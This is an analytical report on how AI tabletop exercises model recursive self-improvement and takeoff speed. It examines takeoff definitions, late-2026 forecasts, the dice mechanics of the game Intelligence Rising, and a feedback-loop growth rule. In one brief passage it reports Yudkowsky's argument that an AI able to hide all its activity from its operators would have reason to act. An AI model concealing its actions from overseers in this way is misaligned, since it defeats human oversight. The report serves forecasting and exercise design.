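# Representing recursive self-improvement and sudden capability jumps in tabletop exercises about AI

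## Self-improving AI, takeoff speed and how tabletop exercises work

A tabletop exercise is a simulation that people play out in conversation. Players take the roles of officials, executives or generals, a facilitator describes an unfolding situation, and the players decide how to respond, usually over a few hours or a day. Emergency planners and armed forces have long used the format. In exercises about advanced AI, the situation is the development of AI itself, so the organisers have to decide how quickly the AI in the game improves and what happens to that pace once the AI is doing the research.

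That last possibility is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, which then do that research better. If the effect is strong enough that each gain in capability arrives sooner than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion. Takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human researchers to AI far beyond them, and people call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes. Informed people disagree about how takeoff will go, but a game cannot be neutral because its rules have to set some pace. Designers may unintentionally assume a slow takeoff if they move AI forward by one even step per round, or a fast one if they script a leap to superintelligence (AI much better than people at nearly everything) in the third round.

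### Good's argument

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, but *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* includes it. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) of putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination.

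Good gave a reason to think that machines could go on producing better machines, but no reason to think that each improvement would come sooner than the one before. This gap matters to anyone who wants to turn his argument into a rule. Suppose the first machine needs twelve months to design its successor. If every later step takes half as long as the last, the steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them fit inside two years. If instead every step takes 50% longer than the last, because the easy ideas are used up first, they take 12, 18 and 27 months. Both series are recursive self-improvement and fit Good's premises, but only the first is an intelligence explosion.

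Good also set a more demanding starting point, a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. Current forecasts start from an AI that is superhuman at AI research but may still be weak at other tasks.

### Feedback, speed and continuity

Arguments about takeoff often fail to separate three questions: whether AI progress drives further progress, how fast it is, and whether it is continuous or comes in jumps. A jump, or discontinuity, is a gain much larger than the recent trend would give in the same time. Progress can be self-reinforcing, fast or discontinuous without being the other two.

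Sceptics of fast AI takeoff and the team behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* both accept that AI progress feeds on itself, but they disagree about how much bottlenecks slow it down. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the sceptics' version of the loop. AIs get a little more intelligent and automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips make the AIs a little more intelligent again. Each cycle requires someone to put up a building or change a regulation, so takeoff takes decades. In the scenario team's account, most of these delays disappear because smarter AI researchers get more out of the chips they already have. The loop can then run inside a data centre, and takeoff lasts about a year.

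The later scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes rapid change without an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind both this scenario and *AI 2027*, discussed it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, and superintelligence is not developed until about 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. This growth comes largely from the number of expert-level AIs, which doubles once or twice a year. Players in an exercise set in that world would still face rapid change, though in the economy rather than in AI capability.

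AI progress can be continuous and still fast, though people often mistake continuity for slowness. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest. No point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but it is too steep to ski down safely. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that has no jumps. In it, AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to doing all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that.

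A jump can also happen without feedback. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online debate over whether AI would advance smoothly, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, cited AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo used little new technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance without doing any AI research or improving a successor. Yudkowsky also argued that smooth causes can have sudden effects. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait, but one that can hide everything has reason to act, so a gain of five percentage points in that skill may change its behaviour completely.

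### What "slow takeoff" means

Most later writers argue with the definition of slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training of language models from human feedback, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because any four-year window containing the one-year doubling would also show a doubling.

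"Slow" is a misleading label for Christiano's slow takeoff. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years it must grow about 19% a year, and to double in one year, 100%. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, which puts growth of 9% and then 41% on the same path. Because the growth rate keeps rising, this is faster than exponential growth, in which the doubling time never changes. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes slow takeoff as typically linear or exponential, which greatly understates the acceleration in Christiano's definition. His path is slow only in the sense that growth passes through intermediate rates. In his picture of a fast takeoff, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

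Christiano's argument for expecting the intermediate speeds was that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepted the first step but disputed the second. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, while companies will select their AIs for it. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design had still produced a mind that generalised much more widely, so such changes must exist. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

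A separate objection is to using GDP to measure takeoff speed. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes the general case, and *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates it with a two-sector economy. As an invented example, suppose AI accounts for 0.1 units of an economy of about 100 and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy stays constant. Total output at the end of each of the first four years is 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. The first twelve-month period in which output doubles begins early in the third year, when total output has risen by only an eighth. Christiano's test therefore classifies the takeoff as fast, even though the AI sector grew by the same factor every year, with no jump and no increase in its growth rate.

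Older vocabulary creates the opposite mismatch. AI Impacts, a research group, compares Christiano's definition with the one in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In an interview about *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expected companies to reach superintelligence while most people were still doing their jobs much as before. A one-year takeoff like that is moderate by Bostrom's scale but fast by Christiano's, because no four-year doubling has come first. Players therefore learn little from rules that promise a "slow" or "fast" game until the designer says how long the takeoff lasts and what marks its start and end.

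### The parts of a tabletop exercise

Each player takes a role. One might run an AI company, another might advise the American president, and a third might speak for the Chinese government. In some games, someone plays the AI. Each player gets a short brief with aims, resources and perhaps a secret.

Play proceeds in turns, each representing a stated amount of calendar time, such as three months. The facilitator opens each turn by describing the state of the world. The players confer, bargain, and announce their actions. The facilitator then decides what those actions achieve, moves the calendar forward, and starts the next turn.

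Facilitators make the rulings by judgement, by rolling dice, or by a mixture of the two. If a ministry tries to inspect every large data centre, a facilitator using judgement decides how far it gets. A facilitator using dice first estimates the chance of success, perhaps 30%, and then somebody rolls a ten-sided die on which a 1, 2 or 3 means success. Dice let unlikely things happen and keep the facilitator from seeming to pick winners, but the facilitator still has to judge the odds.

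The facilitator can also introduce events that no player caused, called injects, such as a leaked memo or a market crash. After the last turn, the players explain in a debrief what they thought was going on and why they chose as they did. The organisers learn from this which decisions were responses to the situation and which resulted from misreading a rule.

None of this determines how capable the AI is in turn four. In a flood exercise, the organisers can copy the water level from a past flood, and the players can't affect the rain. A takeoff exercise has no past case to copy, and its players can affect AI capabilities by buying chips, stealing a rival's model or agreeing to stop. The organisers therefore need a rule for capability growth, which can be a formula, a timetable fixed in advance, or a facilitator's improvised judgement of what should come next, though nobody can inspect an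 improvised rule.

Besides updating the scenario, the rule determines what everyone else has time to do. If a law takes eighteen months from proposal to enforcement, a legislature can pass one, see it fail and pass a better one several times during a ten-year takeoff, but it cannot finish the first during a one-year takeoff. Astral Codex Ten likewise concluded from *AI 2027* that, at that pace, neither a grassroots campaign nor safety legislation would arrive in time, and that safety would depend on a small number of people inside the companies.

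Takeoff speed also matters for rival developers. If freely available models trail the leaders by a year or two, and the intelligence explosion lasts a year or two, then when the leaders pass human level, the free models are only somewhat better than the leaders' models were at the start, and too weak to act as a check on anyone. If takeoff lasts ten years, they may well be strong enough. Safety research is perhaps the most sensitive to takeoff speed, since Kokotajlo thinks a few months are probably too short to work out how to make a superintelligence share human values, and is unsure that even a decade would be enough.

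An organiser's finding that "governments could not keep up" is therefore partly a result of the exercise's growth rule. The finding might still be true and useful, but readers need to know the rule to judge whether it is.

### Where opinion stood in late 2026

The forecasts mix up when takeoff begins with how long it lasts. A person can expect takeoff to start early and still last a long time.

The forecasts that changed most in November 2026 were about when takeoff would start. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also put the chance of AI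 that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of an outside estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

The group has also moved in the other direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

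The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced in mid-November that he had changed his mind over about three months. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasons from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. AI research, he argues, suits such systems even better, because the question is mostly whether a new training recipe works, and a laboratory can measure that. One critic objected that defining a measure the AI cannot game is most of the job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good measures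 already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The reply better addresses whether progress can be measured than where the training data will come from, although Patel does point out that recent gains in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers already work on.

The remaining doubts are mostly about the feedback. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil doubted that better AIs, working with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, could keep improving AI for many orders of magnitude before the process stalled, and so deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence for this scenario is too thin and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo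 gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, for 2027 he predicts systems that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Christiano, who defined slow takeoff in 2018, has also changed his view. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that there is roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory. That outcome would be hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff under his definition. If the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2029, output would have had to double between January 2025 and then, and no such growth is under way.

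The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast falls in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the decisive events come later. His reason, which also applies to games, is that when progress compounds, a small change in how fast it accelerates can shift everything that follows by years.

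## Working out what pace of progress a set of rules assumes

A game's rules assume some pace of AI progress, even if the designers never consciously chose one. Anyone with the rulebook can work out that pace by running the game on paper, with nobody doing anything unusual, and writing down how capable the AI should be at the end of each turn. This gives the game's default path, which the players' treaties, thefts and blockades then change.

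### The check

The table has one row per turn, with columns for the turn's number, the calendar date it ends, and the leading AI's expected capability on that date. The last column is the capability gain per calendar year, calculated from the dates and capabilities.

A game may measure capability in its own levels or points, but it helps to convert these, even roughly, into years of progress at the pace before AI did the research. This report calls the converted score the capability index, or C. If C rises by 3 in one calendar year, AI research is moving three times as fast as it used to, so the research multiplier is 3.

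"Nobody doing anything unusual" means that each team still spends its research budget on research, but nobody signs a treaty, steals a model or blockades a chip factory. People do seem to play this way. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) draws on more than 30 events with early versions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. It reports that in almost all games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technologies, even when earlier advances had turned out to be risky.

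Where dice decide the outcome, the table entry is the average result. A rule that adds 6 points one turn in six has the same entry as a rule that adds 1 point every turn, so a designer who cares about surprises should also note the range.

Suppose a game starts in January 2027, each turn lasts a year, and a laboratory's score, C, starts at 0. The laboratory gains 1 point per turn, plus 1 for every automated research tool it owns. It receives a tool each time C reaches or passes a multiple of 3. C cannot go above 20.

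| Turn | End of | C | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2028 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2029 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2030 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2031 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 2032 | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 2033 | 14 | 4 |
| 8 | 2034 | 19 | 5 |
| 9 | 2035 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 2036 | 20 | 0 |

In the last column, growth is constant for three turns, accelerates for the next five, and then reaches the cap. A group that only has time for three turns will never see the acceleration, so they won't experience recursive self-improvement, even though the designer may believe the game models it.

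Stopping the table too early can also hide a later slowdown. Ord (2026), an Oxford researcher, points out in the mathematical study *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that exponential growth is often just the beginning of an S-shaped curve that later levels off. The early rows look much the same either way, so it is worth adding two or three rows beyond the last planned turn.

In games that leave AI progress to the facilitator's judgement, the capability column is empty. Facilitators can fill it in before play by forecasting their own rulings, or afterwards from the notes of several games. Those who try this may find that they were already assuming a pace of progress.

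### Do steady steps assume a slow takeoff?

A rule that moves AI forward by one step per turn produces steady progress only if each turn adds the same expected number of steps, each turn covers the same amount of calendar time, and each step stands for the same amount of real capability. If a designer breaks any of these conditions, the exercise can still look like a slow takeoff, with no sudden jumps and time for everyone to react, because the AI still appears to advance one step at a time.

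The number of steps per turn stops being constant once success earns more research capacity. In the invented game above, the research tools have this effect. A laboratory that uses its profits to hire researchers gets the same effect with no AI involved, so faster progress in a game does not by itself prove that the rules represent recursive self-improvement. The source of the extra capacity also matters, because a team that poaches researchers from another team speeds up, but the world as a whole may not.

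Calendar time is easier to overlook. If the rules allow one step of progress per turn, and the turns cover 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, the pace doubles every turn. Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that if it shrinks towards zero quickly enough, progress can grow without limit in a finite time, even when every improvement is the same size. If the generation time stays fixed, this can't happen, however fast the improvements grow.

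Ord doesn't expect any real process to reach infinity, and no game needs to, but the delay between generations still matters. If a new AI begins to help with research only on the next turn, the game has a generation time of one turn. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is a policy paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and universities. They note that a company can put improved software back to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. A two-year delay suits a chip factory but is much too long for software. Chan and colleagues list training runs as a possible bottleneck, but at about three months each, eight of them would fit into two years.

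The remaining condition, that every step stands for the same amount of capability, is the hardest to check because it depends on what the score measures. If one point stands for a tenfold rise in the efficiency of AI software, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe efficiencies of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Efficiency then grows exponentially even though the score rises in even steps.

The choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down. Take a quantity that stands at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in successive years. Its yearly gains are 3, 5, 7 and 9, so it is accelerating, but measured in doublings the gains are about 2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, so it is slowing down. Ord's equations track the quantity itself, and he classes this path as faster than linear. Chan and colleagues ask whether the pace of improvement holds up, and by their measure progress on the same path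 fades. The two differ only in scale, but a designer who takes a growth rate from one and a scale from the other will get a game that matches neither.

C avoids most of this confusion because one point equals a year of progress at the recent pace. AI software's efficiency has been multiplying each year rather than growing by a fixed amount, so each point of C represents a multiplication. A constant gain of one point a year means that the recent trend continues.

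Equal steps in a game's capability score can also have unequal effects under its rules. For example, the first three levels might give players better chatbots, while the fourth gives them AI that can do any job. A game with even steps can therefore still contain a takeoff by Christiano's test, which measures economic output.

But if all three conditions hold, and the effects on the world are as even as the steps, the game has no takeoff, because even Christiano's slow takeoff involves acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise contrast an intelligence explosion with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years, and a linear game continues that steady progress.

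A rule that advances AI in steady steps assumes that AI keeps improving at the old pace no matter how much of the research it does, which is different from assuming a slow takeoff. For this to hold, AI's help must either make no difference or exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues treat that exact balance as the border between progress that fades and progress that speeds up once AI has taken over all the research. Such a balance is unlikely to arise by accident. A game with steady steps can still be a good exercise about export controls or jobs, but it can't show how governments would cope with a takeoff.

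### Applying the check to Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a good test case because its designers have publicly described several of its rules and published a study of 43 games. It began at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge in 2017 as an unstructured role-play. Avin and colleagues report that these early games ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years, and that the facilitator decided how technology advanced. A structured tabletop version followed in 2019, and an online version in 2020.

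In the structured versions, the usual teams are the American government, the Chinese government, and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A team chooses two policy actions each turn and assigns its AI "talent", a score that combines researchers, data and computing power, to basic research or products. A team wins by safely developing one of the two technologies at the top of the game's technology tree, or by getting far enough ahead in military, cyber, political or financial power. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or someone deploys the final technology without enough safety work.

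The rules that set the pace come from different documents and different versions of the game. The main sources are the player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*; the web page *Intelligence Rising* from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosted much of the work; and *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, a study of 43 games by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025).

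| Public rule | Version and source |
|---|---|
| Each turn covers two years | General description, CSER; consistent with the online version's American election every two turns, or four years, in Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| Four to six turns of about 30 minutes | Online version, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* |
| Two lanes of technology; four levels, with the final technologies at the fourth | Online version, Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
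| One die per unit of talent assigned to a project | Early structured version, Avin and colleagues |
| Six-sided dice, with success on a 5 or 6 | Online version, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, which gives it for actions |
| +1 talent for some discoveries | Online version, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, on the card for the first general language model |

CSER also describes games that span ten to fourteen years, which makes five to seven turns instead of four to six. This small discrepancy can determine whether the average game reaches the top of the tree.

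The published rules of Intelligence Rising are not quite complete, so the calculation below assumes that a 5 or 6 also counts as success in research, that the online version kept the rule of one die per unit of talent, that a single success completes a project, and that a team can unlock only one level per turn. The starting amount of talent is also a guess. A facilitator may run the game differently.

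Each die fails on four of its six faces, so the chance that all of *n* dice fail is (2/3)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is one minus that:

- with 3 dice, 1 − 8/27, or 70%;
- with 4 dice, 1 − 16/81, or 80%;
- with 6 dice, 1 − 64/729, or 91%.

A discovery brings more talent, which gives a team more dice and makes the next discovery more likely. But each extra die adds only two-thirds as much to the chance of success as the one before it. The fourth die adds about 10 percentage points, the fifth adds 6.6, and the sixth adds 4.4. If a turn can unlock only one level, then even unlimited talent gives at most one level every two years, which is only 1.42 times the average pace of a team with three dice.

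The full table assumes a team that starts at the bottom of the tree with three units of talent and puts all its talent into one lane. The last column also assumes that every level adds a unit of talent, which is more than the published cards establish.

| Turn | Years since start | Average level, talent fixed | Average level, +1 talent per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
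| 3 | 6 | 2.11 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.81 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.35 | 3.68 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.67 | 3.88 |

With fixed talent, growth is constant at 0.70 levels per turn until some teams reach the top. With the reward, the gains are 0.70, 0.77, 0.83 and 0.88, so growth accelerates, but so little that players would hardly notice it given the randomness of the dice. Growth slows in the last two rows because many teams have reached the fourth level, which is the top of the tree, and not because research gets harder. By the end of the fourth turn 45% of teams have reached that level, and by the end of the fifth 77% have.

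Changing one sentence in the rulebook, so that every successful die unlocked a level, would make expected talent grow exponentially. Three dice give one success on average and each level adds a die, so expected talent would grow by a third each turn, from 3 to 4 to 5.3 to 7.1. If the tree had no top, the average team would pass the fourth level at the end of the third turn. The dice, the cards and the two-year turns would not change, so a reader could not tell from the "+1 talent" card alone which of these games it belonged to.

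It is also unclear what the card represents. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies in the game favour projects that increase their research capacity, either directly or by making it easier to attract talent. Either effect could justify an extra die, but only the direct kind would count as recursive self-improvement, because attracting researchers isn't AI improving AI. The extra die is the same in both cases.

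The rules most clearly fail the condition that every step should mean the same. The language card at level one is worth a unit of talent. At level four, a team can pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the game treats as a single system with goals of its own, or comprehensive AI services, a similarly powerful, broad collection of AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call both "radically transformative" and compare this degree of change to that brought by farming or the steam engine. With six dice, a team crosses that last gap in a little over one turn on average.

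On these assumptions, Intelligence Rising has nearly constant growth, a weak feedback loop, a hard cap and an enormous final step. The game is mostly about the years before takeoff, and it represents neither a slow takeoff nor a fast one. A final roll for safety and the facilitator's closing story have to cover everything after the fourth level.

### What the 43 games add

Three facilitators ran the games in the study between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. The researchers left out games that used a "policy tree", a mechanic introduced in 2023. Afterwards, each facilitator separately listed what decision-makers need to know, which storylines kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which the three grouped their answers into themes.

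This method collects experienced people's impressions carefully, but they are still impressions. The facilitators had helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions, and wrote the paper. They had also regularly swapped lessons, so three people noticing the same pattern is weaker evidence than three independent observations would be. Written game reports existed for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players knew more about AI than the general public, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this.

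The study describes patterns with words like "often" and "usually" and does not tabulate when teams reached each level, so the real games can't confirm or correct the averages above.

The rules themselves would produce some of the reported patterns. The study found that companies usually progressed faster than governments could plan for, but the designers say they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. A government also gets only two actions per two-year turn, or eight to twelve in a game of four to six turns. Real governments are often slow, and the limit may fairly represent how little attention a president can spare, but it is an assumption built into the rules.

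Another reported pattern is that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI down without stopping it. If research follows the dice model, a blockade that cuts a team from six dice to three reduces its chance of success from 91% to 70%, so halving its research capacity reduces its progress by less than a quarter. Under the alternative rule, in which every success unlocks a level, the same blockade would cut progress in half.

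The saturating dice may also help to explain why, in many games, more than one team develops the final technology on the last turn. A team with six dice has twice the talent of a team with three but gains only about a fifth of a level on it per turn, so it needs roughly five turns, or ten years, to build a lead of one level. If every success counted, its lead would grow by a whole level each turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention another cause, which is that a published breakthrough, whether from a team or from the facilitator, can bring several companies within reach of the top at once. Both causes could be at work, and we would need the full rules and records to tell how much each contributes.

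### A pace chosen to be too fast

In the first official version of the game, built in 2019, the designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to come away thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected. They also wanted a shorter timeline so that the geopolitics would stay familiar for the whole game.

Avin and colleagues had already listed the sped-up timeline as a limitation in 2020. They doubted that people could realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100. They also thought that large, uncertain changes suited role-play and made the game more dramatic, and that if AI might transform the world within decades, decision-makers should practise for it. They pointed out the bias in every debrief. More designers should do this, because players remember what happened in a game much better than the caveats in its briefing notes.

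The length of a session also affects the pace of progress. Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI*, that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work". Games take four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form. At half an hour per turn, plus an introduction and a debrief, a session has room for perhaps six turns. Teams must climb four levels in that time to face the decision about deploying AGI, so AI must advance by most of a level per turn, whatever anyone believes about the real world. The designers can express their forecast only through the number of years each turn represents.

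By 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had concluded, "to our chagrin", that the sped-up pace was more accurate than their original expectations. They judged that the technology tree from 2020 had been a surprisingly reasonable model of progress up to 2024, though it had missed some things, such as how far small start-ups would lead, rather than the big companies in the game.

This is the designers' assessment of their own game, without a published scoring method, but a rough calculation supports it. In the dice model with the talent reward, the average team needs 4.9 turns, or just under ten years, to reach the fourth level. In a game that started in 2020, that would happen around 2030, and no earlier than 2028. Many informed people would have called that date reckless in 2020. As of late 2026, it is, if anything, slightly later than the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

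The match supports the game's timing up to 2024, which is only two turns of play, but it is not evidence for the shape of the curve. Steady, saturating and exponential rules can all be tuned to pass through the same two points. They give different results later, when AI does most of the research. People still did most of it up to 2024, so the designers had no more data about that later period in 2025 than they had in 2020.

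## Writing the research feedback loop into the rules

A rule for the years when AI does most of the research has to let progress change the pace of further progress. Charles Jones published an equation for this in 1995 to describe human researchers, and many recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt it. A few lines of algebra turn the equation into a rule that a facilitator can apply with a pocket calculator.

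### From the research equation to a growth rule

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the research effort that goes into improving it. Jones's equation is

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much growth rises with effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is duplicated. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth each time A doubles.

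While people do the research, E rises only when somebody hires more of them. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which are averages over three subfields of AI research from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

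A game needs this in terms of C. If software has recently been doubling every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, then a year of progress at the old pace contains 2.67 doublings, and each point of C multiplies the pace by 1.31 that many times over, or about 2.06. As a formula,

m = e^(kC)

The feedback strength, k, is λ − β multiplied by 1.85, the old yearly growth rate of software in natural logarithms. With these figures k is 0.72. (The 1.85 is there because C counts years. If one point stood for a 2.72-fold improvement in software, k would simply be λ − β.)

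If k is above zero, each gain arrives sooner than the last, and C reaches infinity after 1/k years. If k is zero, C rises by one point a year forever, as in the steady-step game. If k is below zero, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, so progress slows. With k at −0.69, for example, C is 0.8 after one year, 1.3 after two and 1.6 after three, even though AI is doing all the research.

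No particular level of intelligence marks the border between these cases, a point *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes about its own, more detailed model. A brilliant AI can be on the fading side if its field has run out of easy ideas. Ord treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before that date.

The exponents are somewhat doubtful. Only one of the three 90% intervals behind the averages lies entirely on the explosive side. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that twice as many researchers working at once get more than twice as much done, whereas Ord describes λ as at most 1. The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate from historical growth rates than either number alone. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ to 1 makes β 0.72 and k about 0.51, so that m takes 1.35 points to double instead of slightly less than one. A game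 needs both the ratio, which determines whether there is an explosion, and the difference between λ and β, which determines how soon it happens.

More efficient software allows more copies of the same researcher to run, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that a model of rising intelligence is still missing. Chan and colleagues account for smarter AI by assuming that capability gains add to the effective workforce in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If a game gives players an AI that can design weapons or run a ministry when C reaches 4, the designer has assumed something that the equation doesn't contain.

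One solution is to keep two scores. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow score can rise sharply while the broad one lags, perhaps because AI research, unlike much other work, gives quick, checkable results. In a game, the narrow score would set m, and the broad score would determine what players can do with their AI.

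### Running a turn

For each team, the facilitator does the following:

1. Read the team's current C.
2. Look up the value of m for that C.
3. Reduce m for any limits, such as a shortage of chips or a decision to put AI researchers on safety work.
4. Multiply m by the length of the turn in years, and add the result to C.
5. Use the new C to start the next turn.

As an example, let m double with each point of C, which is close to the 2.06 above and easier to do in one's head. Then m = 2^C. The game starts at C = 0 with m = 1 and has half-year turns. (A game could also start with a higher m, if AI is already speeding up research.)

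In the first turn, C rises by 1 × 0.5, to 0.5. The multiplier is now 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the second turn adds 0.71 and C reaches 1.21. The third turn adds 1.15, bringing C to 2.36. The fourth adds 2.57, bringing C to 4.93, so the AI has made almost five years' worth of progress in two years.

### Long turns delay the explosion

Even this growth is too slow for the equation the game is supposed to follow. Under that equation, C would become infinite after 1.44 years, before the end of the third turn.

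| Years elapsed | C, exact equation | C, quarter-year turns | C, half-year turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | infinite since 1.44 | 3.06 | 2.36 |
| 2.0 | – | 14.0 | 4.93 |
| 2.5 | – | over 4,000 | 20.2 |

The error comes from step 4, which holds m at its starting value for the whole turn, although m should rise continuously. It resembles the difference between compounding interest yearly and daily, but, as Ord points out, frequent compounding matters far more when growth is faster than exponential. The delay also ends abruptly, with the half-year game going from 20 after two and a half years to about 600,000 after three. In that single turn, the players go from a fast story they can follow to one that makes no sense.

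The remedy is to take smaller steps once m would double within a turn. In this example m doubles with every point of C, so this happens when m times the turn length is 1 or more. The facilitator then raises C in quarter-point steps, each of which takes 0.25 ÷ m years. That is about three weeks at m = 4 and under three days at m = 32. The facilitator continues until the turn's six months are used up, then announces the result. A game that used quarter-point steps from the start would reach infinity at 1.57 years, which is close enough.

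For the doubling rule there is also an exact shortcut, because the correct gain depends only on m times the turn length:

| m × turn length (years) | Add to C |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.70 |
| 1.25 | 2.90 |
| 1.44 or more | the explosion happens this turn |

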